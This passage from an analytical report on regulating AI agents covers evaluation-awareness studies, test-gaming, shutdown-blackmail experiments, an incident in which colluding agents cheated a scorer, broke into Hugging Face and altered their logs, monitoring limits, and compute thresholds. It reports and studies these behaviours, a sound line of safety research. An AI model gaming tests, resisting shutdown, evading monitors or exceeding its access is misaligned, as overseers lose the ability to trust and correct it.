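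In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found two problems with this method. Needham and colleagues had chosen their five questions because they worked well on one model, GPT-4.1, but these drew out less of the ability in some other models. The transcripts of real use also came from a mixture of models, and some models' writing looked more like real use than others'. Every model that judged the transcripts found those from Claude Opus 4.5 the most genuine. This effect accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores and could change which models ranked highest.

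Their own benchmark has 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. For each model, they searched a pool of 20 questions for the set of up to five that best brought out its ability to tell the two apart. A transcript's score is the share of those questions that the model answers with "evaluation". Across 12 models, AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model in each company's family did best. Google's AUROC rose from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.87 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2025 ones because the transcripts differ, but the trend within families is hard to dismiss.

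*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese developers' models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro wrote in its reasoning that the scenario it was given was probably fictional. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the finding to a lab called Neo Research and reports that it also covers Moonshot's Kimi K2.6.

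Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on what a model would detect without being asked, because a direct question prompts it to check. They also assume that the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested. A model could hide this ability by deliberately answering badly.

Reading a model's written reasoning is not a reliable alternative. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six openly available models and found in each a pattern of internal activity that separated tests from real conversations. Another model, rating the outputs on a four-point scale, found no sign of this awareness in at least 93.9% of them, and the outputs it flagged were hardly more likely to come from the prompts with the strongest internal signal. But the low rate depends partly on how the judge scored the outputs. When it rescored the Olmo models'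 outputs on a scale from 0 to 100, it found some awareness in well over half of those from models trained beyond pre-training. How often models' outputs show awareness is therefore still quite uncertain, and the safest conclusion is that a model may be aware of a test even when its output gives no sign of it.

An agent that can't reliably distinguish a real opportunity to seize control from a staged one risks only exposing itself if it acts. In the 1,000-day example, trying to seize control stops being worthwhile if slightly more than 80% of apparent opportunities are staged and a staged attempt earns nothing. Realistic tests could therefore deter a dangerous agent without identifying it, but the deterrent weakens as the agent gets better at recognizing tests.

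### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Tests would still be informative if a model recognised every one but behaved exactly as it does elsewhere. The evidence on this is mixed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Nayan and colleagues, who found that the ability to recognise a test varies independently of the ability to act on that recognition.

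Some models behave better when they think they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), which studied how models' own values bias their answers, found that adding a sentence describing the prompt as part of an evaluation greatly reduced the bias in almost every model tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tried something similar on a task with a tempting way to cheat. Adding such a sentence lowered the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 from 34% of runs to 7%, but lowered that of the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and covered one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If it holds up, a testing method that worked on one version stopped working on the next, which is the sort of failure Cohen predicted.

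By contrast, Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found that all six models they studied made the right decision less often in OpenAI's safety tests than in real use. The tests involved long tasks in which an agent runs into a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation was for raised its score substantially if the description was correct and lowered it substantially if the description was wrong. The models seem to have been guessing what the testers wanted, often incorrectly.

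This is reassuring in one way, because tests that make a system look worse than it is err on the side of caution. But the tests are still unreliable evidence, because the score depends on what the system believes about the test. If a more capable system understood the test better, its score would make it look safer than it is.

The problem appears to be growing, according to developers' own figures. During automated safety audits, Anthropic has investigators examine a model's internal activity and score how far awareness of the test affects what it does. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that awareness shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about whether those choices became better or worse, or by how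 much. Anthropic had given some indication for an older model, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. It found that suppressing the model's internal signs of test awareness modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour, particularly cooperation with misuse, and had limited effects elsewhere. Anthropic allowed that the model might spot people trying to misuse it by wondering whether their requests are tests.

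Heidari and colleagues cite an outside evaluator that declined to judge whether a leading model was aligned, because the model remarked so often on being in a test that the results would have been unreliable.

These experiments show that the third premise no longer depends on imagining superintelligence. Models that nobody thinks could take over the world's infrastructure already recognise many tests, and some behave differently when they do. None of the experiments found a system passing a test in order to escape later.

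### The case for not building them

Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should not be permitted to build a system that might be capable of escaping control if nobody can validly test whether it would. In the interview, Cohen limited this rule to systems that exceed some level of capability and that developers explicitly design to be as competent as possible at long-term goals. He would relax the rule once scientists could show that a particular design was safe. In the meantime, he expects it to block some harmless agents, and he isn't optimistic that anyone can define the dangerous ones precisely.

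Cohen and colleagues did not consider the AI systems of 2024 dangerous in this way. Cohen described that year's chatbots as reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", because most of their ability came from imitating human text. He thought a model might need greater-than-human intelligence to imitate people perfectly, but would use it only to produce text no more effective than a person's. He also thought further training towards a different objective might lead the model to show its full ability, but couldn't say how easily.

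Whether to prohibit agents that can't be safely tested depends on whether developers must prove them safe or others must prove them dangerous. The argument shows that trying to escape would be the best plan for an agent with the wrong goal and a good enough chance of success, and that passing a test would be weak evidence that an agent isn't of that kind. It doesn't show that any given planning agent would try to escape. Someone who thinks the potential benefits are enormous and the chance of danger tiny could accept all of this and still want to build the agent. Cohen answers that everyone could die, so the developer should have to demonstrate safety first.

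### Whether trained models pursue reward

Critics of the incentive argument often object that it misdescribes training. Reward shapes what a network does, but the trained network need not pursue reward or even represent it. The video-game agent that ignored the coin, for instance, had learned a different goal from the one its designers were rewarding. A model trained on thousands of programming tasks might similarly learn good programming habits without learning to pursue a high score.

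In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen concedes that many people would refuse to enter a machine that gave them whatever experiences they chose, and he says that science doesn't understand the brain well enough to explain why. This concession helps the critics, because people also learn at least partly from reward. If they don't reliably end up trying to seize control of their own reward signals, an artificial learner might not either.

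He replies that competition between designs would favour the agents he worries about. An agent that investigates what brings reward, and stays open to any answer, should do better in a complicated world than one that repeats old habits. Developers who select for performance would then tend to select agents that fit his third assumption, even if they didn't intend to.

Some evidence also suggests that models learn to think about how people score them. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its Mythos 5 model reasoned about being graded at significant rates and did not always say so. This is hard to reconcile with the view that a model has learned only good habits, though thinking about a grader is far from wanting to control one.

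The extension to planning agents avoids much of this dispute, because it requires only that the agent have some long-term goal, whatever that goal is. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* explains why training might produce one. Long real-world tasks involve unforeseen obstacles, and a system that changed its target at each obstacle would rarely finish. Training a system to finish long tasks therefore probably also trains it to keep returning to its original target.

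However, an agent can be persistent within a task without having a goal that never ends. It might work stubbornly for a week to repair a database and have no preference about what happens afterwards. Such an agent would be closer to the 10-day agent in the example than to the 1,000-day one. The objection therefore succeeds against the claim that every capable reinforcement learner would resist control, but it doesn't show that developers can keep an agent's goals short-term, particularly if customers want agents that can run a business for years.

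### Guardrails in the objective

Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks and led AI research at Meta for many years, thinks planning agents could be safer than language models. He set out the design in his 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* and calls it "objective-driven AI". With a language model, developers can only try to train bad outputs away. An objective-driven system would use a model of the world to predict the results of possible actions, and then choose the actions with the lowest total cost. Some of the costs would measure progress on the task. Others would be guardrails that the designer builds in and that learning cannot change:

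choose the plan a that minimises C_task(a) + C_guardrail(a)

If LeCun is right, the case for separate treatment is backwards, because planning systems would be the ones people could control. The example doesn't rule this out, since seizing control scores only about 401 more than complying over 1,000 days, and a guardrail that subtracted more than that from any plan to seize control would make the agent comply. Cohen and colleagues' argument applies to agents that maximise the wrong objective, and LeCun proposes giving agents a different one.

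The guardrail is hard to write because the designer has to define "seizing control" in terms that the system can compute from its own predictions, and the definition has to cover every plan the system might consider. Suppose the system considers a hundred ways of gaining control and the guardrail penalises ninety-nine. A person might never think of the hundredth, but a planner searches for the highest-scoring option, and the unpenalised plan is still worth 500. A better planner therefore needs a more complete guardrail. If the guardrail relies on sensors or human reports, the system could also satisfy it by changing what they report, which is the problem in Cohen's third assumption.

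Cohen's own research suggests a partial solution. Cohen has worked on agents that judge an action by its worst result under any hypothesis they consider plausible, whereas a standard agent averages the results, weighting each hypothesis by how likely it seems. If a cautious agent thought its chance of seizing control might be anywhere from 5% to 50%, it would assume 5%, value the plan at 50, and comply for 99. The designer doesn't have to list every forbidden plan, because caution is part of how the agent chooses. But the agent would comply only while it was unsure of its chances, and a more capable agent would probably be more certain.

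LeCun is right that a planner's objective is a better place for a safety rule than a filter on its outputs. His argument would be much stronger if someone had built a capable planner that obeyed its guardrails even when it could gain by evading them. Until then, he is proposing a research programme that might make Cohen's ban unnecessary. Cohen could agree with that, since he would lift the ban for designs that can be shown to be safe.

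### Small steps, monitoring and safety cases

In practice, developers release models somewhat more capable than the last ones, watch what happens, and adjust, rather than banning capable agents or trusting a single test. On this view, the testing dilemma is a problem only for someone who builds an extremely capable agent in one step.

If the incentive argument is right, a small increase in capability could cause a large change in behaviour. Over 1,000 days, an agent with a 9% chance of seizing control would value the attempt at 90 and compliance at 99, so it would comply. If the next version had an 11% chance, it would value the attempt at 110 and stop complying. The first version's record would not have warned developers of this change.

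The argument assumes an agent that maximises its goal and estimates its chances perfectly, and real systems do neither. Some versions would overestimate their chances of resisting control, try too early and fail, and their developers would learn from it. Developing systems in small steps therefore offers protection if mistakes are common and failures are visible. It offers less as systems become better at judging their chances, so developers couldn't assume that a method that had produced several warnings would produce another.

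A related plan is to have weaker AI systems supervise slightly stronger ones, in a chain that begins with people. Cohen considers this unsafe for reinforcement learning agents because an agent powerful enough to take control of its own reward could also raise its supervisors' rewards, giving them a reason not to intervene. He is much more optimistic about a chain of systems that imitate humans, which he compares to an organisation of people.

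Monitoring a system in real use answers the testing dilemma more directly, because there is no test for the system to detect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that in fewer than 0.01% of outputs monitored during internal use, the model worked around a safety control or started other agents with permission checks turned off. It did so to finish the user's task, not to pursue a goal of its own. The monitoring found no deliberate underperformance and no long-term strategic deception.

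This is better evidence about ordinary behaviour than any staged scenario, but it has two weaknesses as evidence about how a system would act when given a rare opportunity. A system that would seize control only if it had a good chance of succeeding will look harmless until then. Monitoring can also miss misbehaviour that a model hides, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning and at completing hidden side tasks without detection. The company calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. It also raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

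A safety case combines such evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. This lets the developer rely on several kinds of evidence and say what each one supports. Li and colleagues recommend that developers measure how easily a model recognises each safety test and report this with the result, because a safety case that relies on a recognisable test has to allow for the model behaving differently in use.

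A developer can also argue that the agent lacks the ability or the access to do serious damage, whatever its intentions. This doesn't require fooling the agent with a staged chance to escape, although the developer still has to check that the agent isn't hiding what it can do. The argument works well for an agent that books travel under a spending limit, and for any system whose worst mistake people could undo. If an agent could defeat both the monitoring and the restrictions, the developer would again have to show that it wouldn't want to, which Cohen and colleagues say nobody knows how to do.

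## Whether present systems are already the agents in question

Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 about agents that nobody had yet built. By late 2026, agents built from language models could finish some software tasks that take a skilled person several working days, and in July hundreds of them had broken into another company's computer systems. Rules for future agents are late if these agents already belong to the class that Cohen and colleagues wanted to ban. Otherwise, it should be possible to identify what they lack.

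### How long a task an agent can finish

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compares agents by their time horizon. An agent's time horizon is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the agent completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed the measure because it was unclear what benchmark scores meant in practice.

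METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and the geometric mean of their successful times becomes the task's length, t. It then connects a model to a scaffold, runs it six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results, which one can write as:

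P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here h is the time horizon, and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The model succeeds half the time when t equals h, and more often on shorter tasks. If β were 1, a model with a 27-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours.

In March 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Between 2019 and 2025, it doubled every 196 days, or about 6.4 months, according to METR (2026). At that pace, the horizon would have grown from one hour in March 2025 to only about nine hours by November 2026.

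Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a 27-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for 27 hours. The horizon also doesn't measure how far into the future an agent's goals extend. In the earlier reward example, the agent that cared about 1,000 days tried to seize control and the one that cared about 10 days complied, yet both could have had the same time horizon.

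The trend is more certain than the exact figures. In January 2026, the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, so Cotra (2026) considered the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. But the 95% confidence interval for the 12-hour estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model. METR has since added longer tasks, but Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the human times for the new set are mostly estimates.

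*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. But if the human times were systematically wrong by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons moved up or down by a factor of 2.3. A 27-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

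Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises as task length increases from 2 to 30 minutes. Extending a system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Cheating can also distort the measurement. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested on the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted such runs.

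### Why long tasks are harder than short ones

If an agent completes each step of a task correctly with probability p, and any mistake ruins the whole task, its chance of completing n steps is pⁿ. An agent that is 97% reliable per step has about a 54% chance of completing 20 steps. At 99% reliability, the chance is about 82% over 20 steps and 55% over 60. Cutting the error rate to a third therefore lets the agent complete tasks about three times as long with the same chance of success, which may be part of the reason that the length of tasks agents can complete has grown so quickly.

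Real agents can often repair their mistakes, for instance by running a program, reading the error message and trying again. Their failures are also less random than the formula assumes. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded on around a third, always failed on around a third, and had mixed results on the rest. With a 50% chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only about 1 task in 64. Success depended mostly on which task the agent got, so an agent with a long average horizon can still be completely unable to do particular things.

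### Competence outside the benchmark

METR's tasks are self-contained and have a clear test of success. Most work isn't like that, and agents do worse at it. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for research tasks that its staff delegated to agents. From March to October, the share that agents completed without anyone stepping in rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for those that would take four to eight hours. Some of the improvement may have come from researchers choosing better tasks to delegate.

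If we treat these tasks as three and six hours long and apply METR's curve to the October figures, the 50% horizon is a little over two hours and the 80% horizon is about 17 minutes. Naam (2026) finds a similar gap in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. At 80% success, horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times longer than those in real work at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google.

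Naam takes this gap as a reason to doubt forecasts of imminent superintelligence, but it is weaker evidence that regulators have plenty of time. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, a 33- to 41-fold increase takes about a year and a half. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer, but the series of real-work figures is still short.

Performance also varies greatly by type of task. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference (running trained models). Judgment is another weak point. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). However, Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task,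 whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

Anthropic's vending-machine trials show this unevenness in a business. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts them as a warning for lawmakers (Kolt also co-wrote the *Science* paper). In the first trial, published in June 2025, Anthropic's model Claude ran a small office shop for about a month, and had to choose the stock, set prices, manage the inventory and make a profit. It identified demand for specialty drinks and found suppliers. But it also sold novelty metal cubes below cost, gave large discounts to employees who asked, and lost money overall. At one point, it proposed to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When someone told it that it was a computer program, it tried to contact Anthropic's security team.

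Anthropic repeated the trial with better models, better oversight tools and a second AI agent as "CEO". The shop did much better in the company's own offices, but at the headquarters of the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish.

The trials used 2025 models, and newer ones would probably run the shop better. Unlike METR's tasks, though, the trials test whether an agent can keep pursuing a goal when the people around it would prefer that it didn't. Claude was supposed to make money, but people could talk it out of doing so, whereas the agent in the incentive argument resists interference. This gives the owner little reassurance, because anyone who came to the shop could steer Claude as easily as the owner could.

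### A threat of shutdown in a simulated company

Anthropic tested whether models would resist being shut down in *Agentic Misalignment*, published in June 2025. The researchers gave a model a harmless business goal and control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive planned to shut the model down that afternoon and was having an affair. The researchers deliberately left the model few ways other than blackmail to protect its goal or avoid the shutdown.

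The researchers ran this test on 16 models from several developers. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash attempted blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. The blackmail stopped when the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict with the model's goal. Explicit instructions not to behave this way reduced the blackmail but did not eliminate it.

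The researchers built the scenario to make blackmail attractive, so the percentages don't estimate how often an agent would blackmail someone in ordinary use. Still, a 2025 language model with no special training in long-term planning did what Cohen and colleagues predicted planners would do. It inferred that a shutdown would prevent it from reaching its goal and acted against the person responsible.

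Anthropic has since reported that no Claude model from Haiku 4.5 (October 2025) onward has resorted to blackmail in this test. Better training may well have removed the behaviour, but by then the scenario was famous and models had become better at recognising tests. In the original experiment, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real and 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was being tested. The later results are therefore encouraging for this scenario but much weaker evidence of how the models would behave in an unfamiliar one.

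### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running many agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill, each in its own isolated environment. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, later spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened. Greenblatt (2026) summarises their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

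One agent concluded that its task had no legitimate solution and set up a message board that OpenAI had not authorised. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents had posted on it, and they soon found a way to cheat that worked on every task. Many mistakenly inferred that the automatic scorer would disqualify answers clearly obtained by cheating, so they began working together to make the cheating look legitimate. About 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July.

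The attack on Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, grew out of this effort and involved about 700 agents. The investigators found that the most common motive in the agents' written reasoning was to learn how the scorer worked in order to trick it or tamper with it. Some agents were looking for solutions to particular tasks, or for credentials and computing resources that the group could use. The Decoder had reported, based on OpenAI's first account, that the agents broke in to steal solutions.

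Several details closely match the incentive argument. Nobody had told the agents to obtain credentials or attack an outside company. They did so because access would help them score well, much as a planner would in Cohen and colleagues' account. They also tried to alter the records of their own actions.

Other details fit less well. The agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people, and they aimed most of their concealment at the automatic scorer. Some "sacrificial" agents ended their own runs so that the others could learn how the scorer reacted. An agent intent on preserving itself wouldn't do that, although agents that had already seen a forbidden answer may have believed they had little left to lose. The goal was also short-term, since an agent had no evident further use for Hugging Face once it had its score.

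The investigation's narrow scope limits the conclusions it can support. The agreement with OpenAI restricted it to the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration in connection with the attack, and excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. Almost all the data came from a single week, but OpenAI says that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May and that the compromise of its own systems continued after 13 July. The incident has since led to lawsuits and official inquiries, which may provide some of the missing information.

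The Decoder reports that agents at Anthropic have also escaped their isolated environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens of other cases across the major AI companies.

### Whether the line has been crossed

On one reading of this evidence, such agents already exist and should be governed separately now. Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) calls the incident "exactly what has been predicted". Theorists had predicted that agents would acquire resources, get around restrictions and tamper with the process that scores them, whatever their final goal was. The systems did all of this while a leading developer was supposed to be supervising them.

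This reading is hard to reconcile with how limited the consequences were. OpenAI said afterwards that it had deactivated the main model involved and restricted access to it, and no agent prevented this. Cohen and colleagues were worried about a system that would anticipate being switched off and take precautions. The agents in July left plenty of evidence on a message board, misunderstood how the scorer worked, and worked for days on a problem that partly didn't exist. If they belong to the class of agents that Cohen and colleagues feared, that class is considerably less competent than they assumed.

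On the other reading, present agents are a nuisance, sometimes a serious one, and the dangerous kind is still to come. People can stop present agents, and those agents are a long way from planning far better than people do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. The vending-machine losses and the weak results on judgment also support this reading.

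But on this reading, it is hard to explain how agents of such modest ability got as far as they did. The agents were "stoppable" only once OpenAI knew what was happening, and by the company's own account, the message boards had been in use for about two months before the attack. A company's ability to switch off an agent is therefore a poor guide to how much damage the agent will do before someone notices a reason to stop it.

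How agents compare with people also depends on the task. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who attempt them, but they are barely adequate at designing evaluations. There may never be a day when agents become better planners than people in general. They could be far better than people at attacking computer networks while still being poor at running a shop, and a network attack is one of the more plausible ways for an agent to escape control. Waiting until agents are better than people at everything could therefore mean waiting until well after the danger began.

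The number of agents further complicates the comparison. Each agent on the message board might have been an unremarkable planner alone, but 1,200 of them together could divide up the work, share what they found and have some members fail on purpose to inform the rest. A human team could do this too, but rarely on that scale or within days of its members first making contact. A definition that compares one agent with one person would leave out what agents can do together.

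Cohen and colleagues' ban covers systems that plan over long periods far better than people do. No public evidence shows that such a system exists, which suggests that the agents they define, if the definition is taken literally, are still to come. The July agents didn't meet the definition, but they did much of what it was meant to guard against. The documented failures of agents already in use support stricter monitoring and tighter permissions, but there isn't yet evidence that a ban on long-term planning agents should cover any existing system.

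### The same model as chatbot and agent

Both readings assume that a line separates language models from agents. The continuity objection is that no such line exists, because language models turned into agents gradually, with each version finishing slightly longer tasks than the one before.

The same model can serve as both a chatbot and an agent. The time horizon is usually reported as a property of a language model, but METR can measure it only by running the model in a scaffold, which it chooses to suit the model. The model that scores 27 hours also answers questions in a chat window. In the Hugging Face incident, most of the activity came from an internal OpenAI model, but roughly 5% came from GPT-5.6 Sol, whose cheating had complicated METR's tests the month before. A law with separate rules for language models and future agents would have had to cover GPT-5.6 Sol under both.

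The objection counts most against the second premise in the case for separate treatment, that the difference between agents and language models creates new dangers. If they differ only in degree, it may seem that the dangers can't be new.

Longer tasks, wider access and larger numbers of agents can create new dangers, even though none of these marks the arrival of a new kind of system. A gradual change in ability can cause a sudden change in behaviour, as with the agent in the earlier example, which complied when its chance of seizing control was 9% but not when it was 11%. Some dangers also appear only when several conditions are combined. An agent working alone gains nothing from a message board, and a model in a chat window can propose an intrusion but has no network to attack.

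Continuity does undermine the link between those dangers and future systems. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 supports the second premise if it contrasts models that answer with models that act. The support is much weaker if the contrast is between present and future systems, because language models already on the market have shown early forms of the behaviour in question.

Continuity also weakens Cohen and colleagues' view that the danger comes from long-term goals, because the July agents apparently needed only the goal of passing a test. That short-term goal was enough because the agents were persistent, had been given a task that at least one of them judged unsolvable, and had more access than OpenAI intended. For the same reason, Cohen's proposal to keep an agent's goals within a short episode relies on a sealed room. It works only if nothing outside the room can affect the agent's score,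 and the July agents believed that something outside could.

Long-term goals still affect how bad the outcome could be. An agent whose goal is a good score has little reason to stay hidden for a year or to keep people from ever switching it off. The *Science* paper's most extreme claim, that people might lose control permanently, depends on agents that combine lasting goals with far better planning than anyone has yet measured. The second premise therefore covers both break-ins, sabotage and tampering by agents with short-term goals, which have been documented, and a permanent loss of control, which remains a prediction about more advanced systems.

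## Ways of drawing the line

If some agents need stricter rules, lawmakers have to identify them by something that officials can measure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold puts two nearly identical systems on opposite sides of a line. A threshold can still be useful if the systems above it are mostly more dangerous than those below. Researchers have proposed basing the threshold on the computation used to train a system, the computation it uses while working, the number of actions it takes on its own, its measured agency, or the size of the company that develops it.

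### Training compute

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). There is a standard rule of thumb for language models:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights, also called parameters, and D is the number of word fragments, or tokens, in the training text. Processing a token takes about two operations per weight (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion tokens, which gives:

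6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is above the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ and below the 10²⁶ used in President Biden's 2023 executive order, which President Trump revoked, and in California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed.

A big practical advantage of training compute is that a developer can calculate it before training starts, so a regulator could stop a system before it exists. A compute threshold also exempts most developers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, had identified 33 models above 10²⁵ floating-point operations by mid-2025, and only two had a numerical estimate above 10²⁶.

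The ban that Cohen and colleagues propose depends on a line of this kind. They would treat a system as dangerously capable if it was trained with enough resources that it might have the dangerous abilities. As Osogami points out, training compute is the only specific criterion they suggest, and they don't give a number. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of proposals for international AI agreements, lists four that would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute. One sets the limit at 10²⁴, one at 10²⁵ and two at 10²⁷. Two of the four would have made it illegal to train Llama 3.1 405B, and the other two would have required it to be licensed or monitored.

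The more serious problem is that developers now get much better agents from less training compute. The same rule of thumb gives these results for Llama and two models from the Chinese company DeepSeek:

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ |
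| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash (2026) | 16 billion | 45 trillion | 4.3 × 10²⁴ |

Both DeepSeek models send each token through only a small part of the network, so N counts only the parameters in use. Counting all 552 billion parameters in V4.1-Flash's main network would give a much larger figure, 1.5 × 10²⁶. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model matches leading closed models on standard agent tests but trails larger ones on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge. DeepSeek built it to run long agent tasks cheaply, yet its pre-training used less than half the EU's compute threshold.

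Smaller coding agents are even further below the line. The model described in *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) uses 3 billion parameters per token and would need about 556 trillion training tokens to reach 10²⁵ floating-point operations. Its developers improved it as an agent by training it on software tasks, including about 800,000 that they made by planting bugs in existing programs.

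The table counts only pre-training, and further training equal to just over 3% of V4-Pro's pre-training compute would put it over the threshold. Whether to count that training is partly a legal question. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that Biden's order didn't specify whether fine-tuning counted, whereas the EU's text includes both fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. It is harder to decide whether to count the work lost when a training run crashes and restarts from an earlier point. It is also harder to decide whether a system's total should include any of the compute used to train an earlier AI system that discovered its more efficient design.

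Later training has also become a larger source of ability. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that newer methods of training models to reason let developers get the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training. GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but did better at coding and search, so a compute threshold could miss the more capable model. Epoch AI expected training compute to start rising again. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that frontier training compute has doubled about every six months. At that rate it grows tenfold in about 20 months, and a fixed threshold would soon cover models well behind the leaders.

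Outsiders can't easily check a borderline case either. When Epoch AI tested its method of inferring compute from benchmark scores, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The method put Qwen-2.5 72B at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, above the EU's threshold, when the true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴.

Training compute is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine first, but regulators can't use it to identify which of them are agents. Even if measured perfectly, it would be the same for a model in a chat window and the same model with a company's passwords.

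### Inference compute

A model can also gain ability after training by using more computation on each task, for instance by reasoning for longer or by trying a problem a thousand times and keeping the best answer. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, offers a rough conversion, in which each "order of magnitude" is a factor of ten:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pre-training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of extra inference

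A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP that uses 10,000 times the normal inference compute would score 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform roughly like a model trained with 10²⁷ FLOP, though its training compute would be well below every threshold in force. Ord warns against relying too much on the formula. Extra inference helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and many methods stop improving long before 10,000 times the normal compute. But an agent that works on software for hours is the kind of system that benefits.

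Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, found that the EU's threshold, Biden's order and the UK's voluntary approach all ignore inference. The obvious repair is to count it. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) suggests a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and inference compute, which has the same form as Ord's formula. Osogami gives four reasons why counting inference would still fail for advanced agents:

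1. **Nobody knows the exchange rate.** Researchers have studied how performance grows with inference for only a few methods, and the results depend on the model and the difficulty of the task. A single weight such as 0.7 would be too strict for some agents and too lenient for others.
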